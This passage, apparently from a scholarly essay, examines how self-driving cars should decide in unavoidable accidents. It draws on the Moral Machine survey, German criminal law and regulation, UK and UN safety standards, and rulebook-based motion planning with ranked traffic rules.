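Awad, Dsouza and colleagues ran the largest international survey of these distinctions, reported in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*. Visitors to the Moral Machine website could choose a "Classic" mode with three trolley cases in random order. In each, an empty boxcar was about to hit five people, and the question was "What should the man in blue do?"

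In the Switch case, a man could divert a boxcar heading towards five people to a side track, where it would hit one person. In the Loop case, the side track led back towards the five, so the boxcar would stop only because it hit the person there. In the Footbridge case, he could push a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path. The researchers used answers from people who had completed all three cases, in countries with at least 200 such people.

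Averaged across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The percentages varied, and people were more willing to accept a sacrifice in countries where it is easy to form new relationships. The sample was far from representative. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men and 75% were under 32.

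These figures offer little support for a strict ban on killing by action, since four in five respondents would have a bystander kill one person to save five. They also suggest that using someone as a means matters less to people than the Footbridge case alone implies. In Loop, the victim's body stops the boxcar, as in Footbridge, but support is only nine points lower than in Switch. It falls by another 21 points in Footbridge, where the man has to push somebody. A car doesn't push anyone by hand, so the Footbridge result may be a poor guide to what people would accept from a car.

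The survey cannot show which baseline people would choose for a car, because the rails determine the baseline in all three cases. Björn Meder and colleagues came closer to testing this in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), which reported two experiments with about 1,600 people. A car could stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, or swerve, and either might lead to a collision. When participants knew the probabilities, their preferences shifted with those probabilities. When the probabilities were unknown, preferences shifted less, and many people treated braking in lane as a reasonable default even where it did not minimise the expected loss. The main Moral Machine survey, which showed every outcome as certain, found only a weak preference for inaction.

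### Diverting harm in German criminal law

Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White argue that a rule for cars that ignores the difference between doing and allowing harm would probably contradict basic standards of legal thinking. In German criminal law, for example, intentional killing normally carries at least five years in prison (section 212 of the Criminal Code). Failing to help at an accident carries at most one year, and only where help was necessary and could reasonably be expected (section 323c). Section 13 treats an omission as equivalent to killing only if the person had a special legal duty to prevent the death. Parents have this duty towards their children, and so do people in charge of dangerous things, such as drivers.

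Someone who diverts harm needs a justification. Section 34, on necessity, permits an act that averts a present danger if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it damages. On the prevailing view, lives cannot be added up, so five lives do not outweigh one. In the standard example, which the legal scholar Hans Welzel published in 1951, a railwayman sees a runaway goods train heading for a full passenger train and switches the goods train to a track where it kills a few workers. Most German lawyers would call this unlawful. Section 35 excuses people who act to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them, so it does not cover a railwayman saving strangers. Some scholars would excuse him anyway, on grounds that are not in the code.

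A different doctrine applies to a lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers. The lifeguard has two duties to act. Under the unwritten rule on conflicts of duties, the lifeguard may save either swimmer and commits no crime by failing to save the other. But if a duty to rescue conflicts with a duty not to kill, the duty not to kill normally prevails.

When a car's brakes fail, the legal answer may depend on whether staying in lane counts as an omission or as killing. If it counts as an omission, the duty to save the people ahead conflicts with the duty not to kill the person to the side, and the car should not swerve. If it counts as killing, two duties not to kill conflict, and no manoeuvre satisfies both. In that case, some German scholars would extend the lifeguard's rule and let the driver choose, while others would apply section 34.

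Section 34 poses an additional problem for programmers because it requires a present danger, and nobody is yet in front of the car when an engineer writes the rule.

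## Legal status: right of way, fault and what governments have ruled

One of the two pedestrians at the crossing is walking on red and the other on green, and many people would think this difference important. A decision rule can take it into account, but "legal status" covers several facts, and the designer has to choose among them. Compliance is whether a person is obeying traffic law, right of way is who must yield to whom, and fault is who created the danger. The person at fault may be nowhere near the road, like a mechanic who fitted the brakes badly.

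At the crossing, compliance favours the pedestrian on the right. Right of way does too, since the car has a green light in its own lane and would face a red one if it swerved. Fault is less clear. At 50 km/h on a dry road, a car needs about 13 metres to stop once the brakes engage. This car was 20 metres away, so with working brakes it would probably have stopped for the pedestrian crossing on red. Much of the fault may therefore lie with whoever built or serviced the brakes, but they are not at the scene. If somebody at the scene has to bear the harm, one could argue that it should be the passenger, who benefits from the trip, and that the car should therefore steer into the island or the parked trucks. But a taxi passenger is no more to blame for the brakes than the pedestrians are.

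Many traffic codes let a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb on green finish crossing if the signal changes halfway, and require drivers to wait, even drivers with a green light. A car that only checked the colour of the signals would wrongly class this pedestrian as a lawbreaker.

### Jaywalking in New York and California

Legal status also depends on place and date. In New York City, crossing in the middle of a block or against the signal was an offence until a law passed in 2024 made both legal. People who cross outside a crosswalk still do not have right of way and must yield to traffic. Jaywalking remains an offence in California, but under the Freedom to Walk Act, in force since January 2023, police may stop a pedestrian for it only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision.

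A car that gave less protection to people crossing illegally would have treated the same New Yorker, making the same crossing, differently in 2023 and 2026. A software update could handle the change in the law, but it is harder to believe that amending the city code changed how much protection that person should get. People who favour such a rule probably care about something that illegality is supposed to indicate, such as recklessness. The Californian test comes closer to identifying recklessness, but even a reasonably careful person doesn't expect an approaching car's brakes to fail.

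The car may also get the pedestrian's legal status wrong. It can store local laws with its maps, but it often cannot see the pedestrian's signal. It can infer from its own green light that the pedestrian has a red one, but the pedestrian signal may be broken or a police officer may be waving people across.

### Should lawbreakers get less protection?

The best argument for less protection is that people who follow the rules should be able to rely on them. The pedestrian on green could not have avoided this accident, while the one on red could have waited. If the car swerves, one person is harmed because of another's choice. Lawlor made a similar argument for staying in lane.

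Another argument is that some pedestrians would cross more carelessly if they could count on cars to swerve for them. This seems weak for brake failures, which are so rare that hardly anyone would think about them when crossing, and the risk of being hit already gives people a good reason to be careful.

On the other side, the usual penalty for crossing on red is a small fine, and no court would sentence anyone to death for it. A defender can reply that the car isn't punishing anybody, and that since someone will be hit anyway, legal status is a fairer way to choose than a coin toss. That reply works when the options are otherwise equal, but not when legal status outweighs extra lives. If the rule counts harm to a person crossing on red as 10% less bad, eleven people on red count as 9.9, so the car would hit them to spare ten people on green. A designer can prevent this by using legal status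 only to break ties.

Children are a problem even for a rule that uses fault only as a tie-breaker. Under section 828 of the German Civil Code, children under seven are not liable for damage they cause. Children aged seven to nine are not liable for damage they cause in an accident with a motor vehicle, unless they caused it on purpose. So a nine-year-old who runs across on red has broken a traffic rule but is not liable for the resulting damage. The rule would need an exception for children, which brings back the problem of judging age from camera images. Some adults are blameless too, such as a person with dementia or a blind person who heard the sound signal for the other half of the crossing.

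### How knowing the law affects moral judgement

People's views about what a car should do may depend on what they think the law is. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, tested this in an online experiment with 952 adults in the United States. Participants read about a driverless car that swerves away from a falling tree and towards two cyclists on a trail. It can carry on and seriously injure both cyclists, or swerve again into a ditch and seriously injure its owner in the back seat. The car goes into the ditch.

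Before learning the outcome, each participant read one of three statements about the law, chosen at random. In one version, the law required the car to give priority to its passengers. In another, the car had to minimise casualties without favouring its passengers. In the third, no law covered the matter. Participants then judged the decision to sacrifice the passenger.

| Law in the story | Morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required | Participants |
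|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% | 311 |
| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 331 |
| No law | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% | 310 |

Switching from the first law to the second raised the share of people who thought the sacrifice was required by 14 percentage points, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. But people did not simply follow the law. Even when it put passengers first, nearly twice as many thought the sacrifice was required as thought it was prohibited.

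Nobody in the story breaks a traffic law, so the experiment doesn't show whether jaywalking laws have the same effect. If they do, basing a car's weights on surveys is a problem, because respondents who would spare the pedestrian on green may partly be repeating the traffic rules they grew up with. Huang describes a possible feedback loop in which people come to approve of a rule partly because it is the law, and their approval then strengthens support for that law. A later survey would seem to confirm that the government had chosen well.

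Huang also asked the 106 people who thought the sacrifice was prohibited which parties bore some moral responsibility for it, and they could name more than one. Two thirds named the company that made the software, 43% lawmakers, 32% the owner and 11% the software itself.

### Germany's rules

In 2016, the German transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules, and rules 7 to 9 deal with unavoidable accidents.

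Rule 7 gives human life "top priority", so a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that the rule has exceptions. Hitting a road tanker, for example, damages property but may also cause an oil spill. The commission adopted the rule anyway because cars can follow it with existing technology and it should reduce harm in most cases.

Rule 8 concerns choices between one life and another. The commission held that these choices depend too much on the particular situation for anyone to program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". A programmer has to decide without knowing the circumstances, while a court can look at everything that happened and decide that a driver who killed one person to save others acted unlawfully but was not culpable.

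Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These last two provisions are hard to reconcile, since a car that steers towards one person instead of five seems both to reduce the number of injuries and to offset one victim against the others.

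Part of the difficulty comes from a February 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act. The provision allowed the armed forces to shoot down a passenger plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon. The court held that the state would treat the innocent people on board as mere instruments for saving others, which violates their human dignity. It did not accept that they could be sacrificed because they were going to die anyway.

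The Ethics Commission thought programming a car was different because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but lowers everyone's risk at the time it is required. By the same reasoning, a rule that minimises the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

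That condition is hard to meet. Imagine 1,000 accidents, each with five people in one lane and one person in the other. If the cars choose a lane at random, about 3,000 of the 6,000 people die. If they always hit the smaller group, 1,000 die. The vaccination argument works for someone who is equally likely to be any of the six people, because their risk of death falls from one in two to one in six. It doesn't work for someone who always walks alone, whose risk rises from one in two to certainty.

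The commission then backed away from its own argument. It refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but added that if several lives are already under immediate threat, a different decision might be right, and it seemed reasonable to choose the option that kills the fewest people. The members did not reach a consensus and called for more research. Their distinction doesn't settle what to do with five people ahead of the car and one to the side, because the answer again depends on the choice of baseline. All six may count as already under threat, since the car could hit any of them, or the one at the side may count as safe until the car swerves.

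In 2021 Germany's parliament passed the Autonomous Driving Act, which amended the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e of the amended law requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority. Where harm to human life is unavoidable, the system must not use "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (translated in Kirchmair, *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, 2023). The official explanation of the Act refers to the commission's findings (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2021), but parliament adopted neither the ban on offsetting victims nor a requirement that cars save the greater number.

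A government decree of 2022 added a rule that a car must not rank the protection of other people below that of its occupants, though it doesn't have to put its occupants last. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule". In 2016, news outlets had reported a Mercedes executive as saying that the company's cars would put their occupants first. Huang points out that the executive may only have meant that a certain rescue should come before an uncertain one, and the company denied favouring anybody.

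Kirchmair thinks German law leaves too much unresolved. Most German legal scholars derive the rule against adding up lives from human dignity. Kirchmair replies that other European countries have different constitutions, and that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to take reasonable precautions against deadly accidents. Kirchmair thinks this duty supports minimising harm, potentially even where a car would kill one person to save several.

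### "Careful and competent"

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft with ten principles. The consultation ran until September, and the statement was still a draft when MPs debated the rules on 25 November, according to Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026). The government expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

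The draft would require cars to obey traffic law, stay under control, respond to hazards and behave predictably. It does not mention trolley-style dilemmas. Under principle 6, the closest to the subject, a car should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". When a risk arises, the car should minimise the potential for harm. It is unclear whether this means hitting as few people as possible, because a car that always did so would increase the risk to people who walk alone, and the draft does not specify whether they count as a group.

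The Department for Transport considered setting a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against this because Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce enough data, and because collision figures come too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

The United Nations adopted a similar standard on 24 June 2026 in its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must have audited safety systems and monitor their cars after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules rely on a "safety case", a structured argument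 with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, instead of a single measure of performance.

China helped write the UN rules and is now preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In 2025, its science ministry issued ethics guidelines for research on automated driving. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety and the states write traffic law. In 2016, the federal road safety agency listed ethical considerations among the topics makers of self-driving cars should address, but it dropped ethical considerations from its guidance in 2017.

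### How law can shorten a specification

A ban on personal features removes inputs from the decision rule. For example, if a rule may only distinguish humans from animals, the Moral Machine's 2.8 billion random pairings shrink to 400, because only 20 groups remain for each side. The ban also removes interactions between banned and permitted features.

The German ban on using personal characteristics does not obviously cover whether someone is obeying the law, since crossing on red is something a person does. But the ban does cover age, so a designer who gives lawbreakers less protection cannot make an exception for children and has to treat a five-year-old who crosses on red like a reckless adult. That is a good reason to give all lawbreakers full protection.

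The ban may also affect how a car predicts injuries. An elderly pedestrian is more likely to die than a young one hit at the same speed, so a car that used this fact to minimise expected deaths would steer towards the young one. Its choice would depend on age, even if the designer called this a medical prediction rather than a judgement about whose life matters more.

Leaving age out of the formula is not enough to prevent age discrimination, because a neural network trained on camera images might learn to respond to height or gait without anyone intending it. A regulator could check for this by replacing an adult with a child in a simulated accident and seeing whether the car chooses a different manoeuvre.

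Under the British draft, cars should be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. This is compatible with the German ban. A car can slow down near a school because children are more likely to run out, and still ignore age when it can no longer avoid hitting somebody.

A general standard such as "careful and competent" is short because it leaves the details to whoever applies it. An examiner can use it to judge a situation that nobody listed in advance. But engineers can't put the phrase into a planner, so they still have to write or train software that picks a manoeuvre.

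The phrase "careful and competent" is also vague. The Department for Transport reports that no clear definition emerged from its call for evidence. Respondents mostly described ordinary good driving, such as anticipating hazards, controlling the vehicle and obeying the rules. This helps with avoiding accidents but tells us little about the crossing, because even a careful and competent driver has no practised response to choosing between two pedestrians when the brakes have failed. The main thing such a driver could have done is keep the car in good repair. Salisbury reports the Institute of the Motor Industry's complaint that the draft has no competence requirements for the people who maintain and repair self-driving cars.

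### Does the duty of care already solve the problem?

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford who has worked on the question with Ford, believes existing law contains a solution. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that traffic laws, court decisions and jury instructions together form a social contract, under which each driver owes a duty of care to everyone else on the road. A driver must normally obey the traffic code, but may depart from it when this is necessary to avoid a collision and endangers nobody else. For example, a self-driving car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way.

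If someone breaks their own duty, for example by running a red light, the car still owes them care and must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them. But it may not endanger anyone else to do so. If a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane when there is oncoming traffic, the car should brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane, even if it then hits the cyclist. Gerdes says the conflict should be resolved with "the person who created it".

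This approach is more attractive than giving less weight to harm suffered by lawbreakers. The cyclist's life counts as much as anyone else's, and the car will use an empty lane to save it. Fault only limits where the car may shift the danger. The approach also requires little information, because a car can usually detect that somebody has entered its lane even if it can't predict how badly a collision would injure each person. Gerdes thinks calculating injuries instantly is practically impossible, and that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability.

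Gerdes's principle works less well when nobody on the road has done anything wrong. He accepts that mechanical failures and falling trees can also cause collisions. In Huang's story, the car following this principle would probably brake and hit the tree, because swerving endangers the cyclists. Once the car has swerved, driving into the ditch seems to be the only way to keep the cyclists out of danger. That answer is defensible, but Gerdes finds it "unpalatable" for cars to sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people.

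The pedestrian crossing on red broke a duty, and whoever was responsible for the brakes may have too. The car should stay in its lane if the pedestrian created the conflict, but arguably should hit the island if the brake failure did. Applying the principle therefore requires someone to decide which failure created the conflict, and a court might take months to do that.

If both pedestrians have a green light, the car cannot avoid breaking its duty to one of them. It could stay in lane because the person to the side is not yet involved, but that choice would be based on the baseline rather than on fault.

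The principle can also lead to harsh results when one harm is much smaller than another. Suppose a child cycles into the car's path, and the only way to avoid killing the child is to clip a parked car and break its driver's wrist. Under a strict ban on involving others, the car would hit the child. Gerdes could allow an exception for minor injuries, but the car would then have to compare injuries after all.

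His approach forbids the car to endanger one uninvolved person to save five. But if the brakes fail with five people crossing legally ahead and one crossing legally to the side, the manufacturer still has to choose whom the car should hit. If all six count as involved, his approach gives no reason to prefer hitting the one. German law does not allow the choice to depend on age or sex, but it does not settle whether five deaths are worse than one. The British draft would have the car minimise harm but does not specify how to measure it.

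## Rules ranked by priority

Laws and standards require a car to do several things at once, and in an unavoidable accident it cannot do them all. Someone has to write down how bad each breach is and which breaches matter more. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a format for this, called a rulebook, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They used rulebooks in the software of nuTonomy, the self-driving car company where they worked.

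A rulebook ranks outcomes, where an outcome is a full account of how everyone at the scene moves, including the car. Each rule is a violation metric, a function $r$ that gives every outcome $x$ a number $r(x)\ge 0$ for how badly it breaks the rule. Zero means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. If any speeding simply scored 1, the rule would not favor 50 km/h over 90 when the car had to speed. How a rule scores violations matters a great deal in an unavoidable-harm scenario, because the car will break some important rule whatever it does.

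The rulebook itself is a finite set of rules with a ranking, which may be partial. The designer can put one rule above another, give them equal rank, or leave them unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if every rule on which $x$ does worse is outranked by a rule on which $x$ does better:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y), \text{ there is an } r' \text{ above } r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y).$$

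If the designer ranks all the rules in a single line, the result is called lexicographic choice, after the way dictionaries order words. The car compares two outcomes on the top rule and turns to the next rule only if they tie. Even a small difference on a higher rule therefore outweighs any amount of violation of the rules below it.

No outcome counts as infeasible. A path that hits somebody gets a high number, so the car can still "choose the least catastrophic option", as Censi and colleagues put it, even when every path hits somebody. If the planner considers finitely many manoeuvres, there is always at least one that no other beats.

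### Three manoeuvres at the crossing

Suppose the car with failed brakes has three rules: don't hit people outside the car, don't endanger the passenger, and don't run red lights. Its planner predicts these violations.

| Manoeuvre | People outside the car hit | Passenger's chance of death | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Swerve right | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Hit the island | 0 | 40% | 0 |

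The designer ranks both rules about people above the rule about red lights, but does not rank the pedestrian rule against the passenger rule. Staying in lane is then better than swerving right, because the two options do equally well on both rules about people and only the swerve runs a red light.

Staying in lane and hitting the island are incomparable because staying does worse on the pedestrian rule, hitting the island does worse on the passenger rule, and no rule outranks either of these. Swerving right and hitting the island are incomparable for the same reason.

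Adding a priority between the pedestrian rule and the passenger rule completes the order. If the pedestrian rule ranks higher, the order from best to worst is island, stay, swerve. If the passenger rule ranks higher, it is stay, swerve, island. The German decree that forbids ranking other people below the occupants would rule out the second order. It would allow equal rank, but that leaves the pair incomparable because neither rule is above the other. To compare them, the designer would have to merge the two rules into one number and decide what chance of killing the passenger is as bad as hitting a pedestrian.

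Censi and colleagues see incomparable pairs as useful because such pairs let engineers settle details that the specification doesn't need to fix. In their example, a car passing a stationary vehicle can stay in its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room, and either may be fine. At the crossing, the same freedom would leave the choice between a passenger and a pedestrian to whoever finishes the software. But Censi and colleagues expect developers to keep adding priorities until the ranking is complete, and they want public regulation, not engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability.

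### What can be added safely

A regulator might publish a short rulebook and let manufacturers extend it. This works only if the manufacturers' changes can't overturn the regulator's decisions. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change meet this condition. A developer may add a priority between two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank into one (for instance, by adding them up with positive weights), or add a new rule below all the others. After any of these changes, every outcome that was strictly better than another is still strictly better.

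For added priorities, the definition shows why. Each verdict depends on some rules outranking others, and a new priority removes none of those rankings.

Adding a rule anywhere except the bottom of the rulebook can change existing verdicts. Suppose the options at the crossing, from best to worst, are the island manoeuvre, staying in lane and swerving, and someone adds the rule "stay on the road surface", which only the island manoeuvre breaks. At the top of the rulebook, this rule makes the island manoeuvre the worst option. If the rule is left unranked against the pedestrian rule, the island manoeuvre and staying in lane become incomparable again. In the middle, it can reverse verdicts between outcomes that tie on every rule above it. At the bottom, it can only separate outcomes that tied on every other rule.

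So the theorem guarantees only that designers can safely add minor rules at the end of the list. A designer who has overlooked something serious has to insert it near the top and then recheck everything the old rulebook got right. Designers could avoid this only if they thought of moral considerations in order of importance.

### Putting fault first

Censi and colleagues tested the planner of a test car, a Renault Zoe, in an unavoidable collision. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, both moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. One was in the car's lane, driving against the traffic, and the other was in the oncoming lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h), and the researchers limited its braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage on a dry road. At that rate it needed almost 13 metres to stop,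 so it was bound to hit something.

The violation metric was the car's expected speed at impact. With one rule for all collisions, the car swerved away from a wrong-way vehicle in its lane and hit the vehicle in the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked the rule against collisions that would be the car's fault above the rule against collisions caused by others. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

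The car accepted a faster impact to avoid being at fault. One can defend that choice by arguing that people who follow the rules should be able to rely on them, but the same ranking would keep the car in its lane even if staying there would kill the other driver and swerving would only scratch somebody's bumper. A designer can prevent this by placing a rule about human injury above both collision rules. Fault would then matter only when two manoeuvres caused exactly the same injury, which almost never happens.

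### From fifteen rules to two hundred

In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, for cars that drove themselves only in a limited area and under limited conditions. Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the rules of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals", in roughly a dozen ranked groups. That is far fewer than the 24 million dilemmas the Moral Machine could generate without its fully random category, but the estimate covers only the rules needed to describe driving in one place. Nobody has shown that 200 rules would give acceptable answers in unavoidable accidents.

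Writing even one traffic rule as a function takes work. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to do so. Many researchers use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true over time, such as "the car is always below the speed limit" or "the car eventually stops before the line". Some versions also measure how far a path is from compliance, so a planner can use the formula as a violation metric.

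Legal language is often too vague to translate directly into a formula. German law, for example, requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance. One group worked with legal experts to turn this into a formula, drawing on court decisions and a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. Manas and colleagues report that most projects cover only part of the law, such as motorway driving or simple junctions. They call encoding a full traffic code, and keeping it up to date, "daunting".

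A precise formula can still measure the wrong thing. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares two paths around a broken-down vehicle. Both cross the lane boundary by the same distance, but only one returns to the lane. A standard metric scores them the same because it records only the largest deviation. The paper therefore introduces a metric that combines how far the car strays with how long it stays outside the lane.

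### Do people agree with the ranking?

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules as formulas and checked them against human preferences. They calculated that 19 rules can be ordered in more than $10^{35}$ ways, counting partial rankings, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Preventing collisions and staying on the drivable surface are in the top group. Progress and passenger comfort come last.

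The preferences came from an existing dataset of 92 traffic scenarios, in which people had compared pairs of possible paths. The ranked rules agreed with the majority 80.9% of the time. A random forest, a statistical model trained on such answers, reached 82.3%. Individual respondents typically agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so the ranked rules did nearly as well as one could hope. However, this agreement concerned lane changes and safe distances, so it is weak evidence about whom a car should hit.

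In one case where the rulebook and most people disagreed, several pedestrians were walking close to the car. The rulebook ranked keeping a distance above driving predictably, so it favoured evasive manoeuvres such as changing lanes. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem by approaching it. This is an interaction, because the importance of distance depends on who closed the gap. A rulebook can represent it by splitting the distance rule in two, as Censi and colleagues did with collisions, but each split adds a rule that has to be ranked.

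Chang and colleagues also tried giving each scenario its own ranking of the groups, which raised agreement to about 86%. They appear to have tuned the rankings on the same answers they used to score them, so some improvement was to be expected. Using a separate ranking for each scenario is also closer to the lookup table, and a car would have no ranking for a new kind of accident.

The wording of a rule also affected the results. When the researchers changed "the whole car must be on the correct side of the road" to "the car's centre must be on the correct side", the rulebook's preference changed in 69 comparisons, and agreement fell by about two percentage points.

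ScenicRules is mainly a benchmark for driving software. It contains 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California, and a search program varies speeds and distances to provoke failures. Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving programs, and in the near-accidents each broke at least one rule in more than nine out of ten runs. They score a run by adding up the weights of the rules the car broke. With four rules, the weights might be 8, 4, 1 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds more to the score than breaking all the others together. The score doesn't depend on how badly the car broke each rule, so in this part of the benchmark brushing against a pedestrian adds as much to the score as killing one.

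### When a tiny difference decides

A weakness of strict priority is that a tiny difference under a higher rule outweighs any difference under a lower one. Suppose the top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians. One path has a 10.0% chance of hitting a pedestrian and will kill the passenger, while another has a 10.1% chance and leaves the passenger unhurt. The car takes the first path, even though the difference of 0.1 percentage points is far smaller than the likely error in its predictions.

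In ordinary driving, most sensible paths hit nobody, so they tie at zero on the top rules and the choice depends on the lower ones. In unavoidable-harm scenarios, which people worry about most, each path will usually score slightly differently on the top rule. The choice then depends on that rule's formula alone, and the other 199 rules have no effect.

Using probabilities in the top rule makes things worse, because almost every journey carries some chance of hitting someone. A strict ranking would then keep the car parked, since reaching the destination is near the bottom. Halder and colleagues' planner avoids this by predicting a single future for each path, in which everyone else keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction. That makes the ranking usable, but the planner then doesn't account for the possibility that a child on the pavement will run into the road.

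Halder and colleagues handle tiny differences by grouping violations into intervals. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might fall in the same interval, while exceeding it by 10 km/h falls in a higher one. If two paths fall in the same interval, they tie and the next rule decides between them. This can reverse the paths' original order, which is often what a designer would want. But wherever the boundaries are, two almost identical violations can fall on either side of one, and the tiny difference between them then outweighs all lower-ranked rules again.

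Ignoring any gap smaller than, say, 1 can leave the car without an answer, though it may seem simpler than using intervals. Suppose three paths have violations of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on the top rule, and 3, 2 and 1 on the rule below. The second path beats the first because the gap on the top rule is too small to count and the second does better on the lower rule. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third, because a gap of 1.2 does count. Every path loses to another, so none is the least bad and this method fails on coverage. Fixed intervals prevent this because they give each path a definite place on each rule.

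### Fast enough to use

At the crossing, the car has about a second and a half. The usual way to apply a strict ranking is to find the best score on the top rule, then the best score on the second rule among the paths that achieve that top score, and so on. Halder and colleagues tested this method with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took 4.9 seconds on average and failed to find a path in about half the scenarios.

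Their own method took 0.38 seconds. Once each violation is a whole number, the planner can combine them into one number, with the top rule in the leading position. A worse violation of the top rule then always gives a larger number, whatever the other violations are, just as 400 is more than 399 because its first digit is higher. Twelve rules fit into 52 binary digits, and the planner looks for the path with the smallest number. A priority order over intervals is therefore the same as a weighted sum with very unequal weights.

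In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave up strict priority for faster computation. They work mainly at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary. Their controller has nine families of rules in four tiers, for safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. It squares each tier's violation and multiplies it by a weight. The weight for safety is a thousand times that for traffic law, which is a thousand times that for comfort, which is a hundred times that for efficiency. A traffic-law violation therefore outweighs a safety violation once it measures about 32 times as large ($\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$), and an efficiency violation outweighs a comfort violation once it measures more than 10 times as large. Because small numbers become tiny when squared, the controller can accept a trivial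 breach of a safety rule for a large gain in another tier.

With a time limit on the calculation, the controller typically took 28 milliseconds to plan and never more than 104. In 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo recordings, a separate program checked its driving against 25 rules. On the 16 rules that concern safety and traffic law, the controller complied 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human drivers. Giving all four tiers the same weight lowered compliance on these rules by about 0.9 percentage points, so the ranking helped slightly.

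Twelve of the 25 rules, including those on stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, have no counterpart in the controller. Hajieghrary and colleagues explain that the controller did well on these rules because they seldom applied or because it happened to satisfy them while following others. High compliance in ordinary traffic therefore doesn't reliably show which rules a specification contains.

Developers can also train a driving system to follow rules. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used a neural network that turns camera images and a navigation instruction into steering and throttle commands. They encoded three parts of the British Highway Code, on safe speed, following distance and priority for pedestrians and other road users. The network first learned to imitate recorded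 driving in a simulator. They then rewarded it for obeying the rules and penalized it for straying too far from the recordings.

When trained only by imitation, the network never slowed down as required for pedestrians who had priority. With the best version of the reward, it slowed down in every test case. Overall compliance rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, though following distance improved only slightly. These tests scored the network's commands on stored images, so it was not driving.

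The reward averages the results for whichever rules apply without ranking them, so failing to yield to a pedestrian lowers the reward as much as following another car too closely. Training also doesn't guarantee that the car will follow the rules afterwards, because the finished network computes its commands without checking them against the rules.

### What the top rule measures

If the top rule decides most unavoidable accidents, its formula matters a great deal. Censi and colleagues suggest "kinetic energy transferred to human bodies", so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone at least slows down. Choosing this formula settles several moral questions, even though it sounds like neutral physics.

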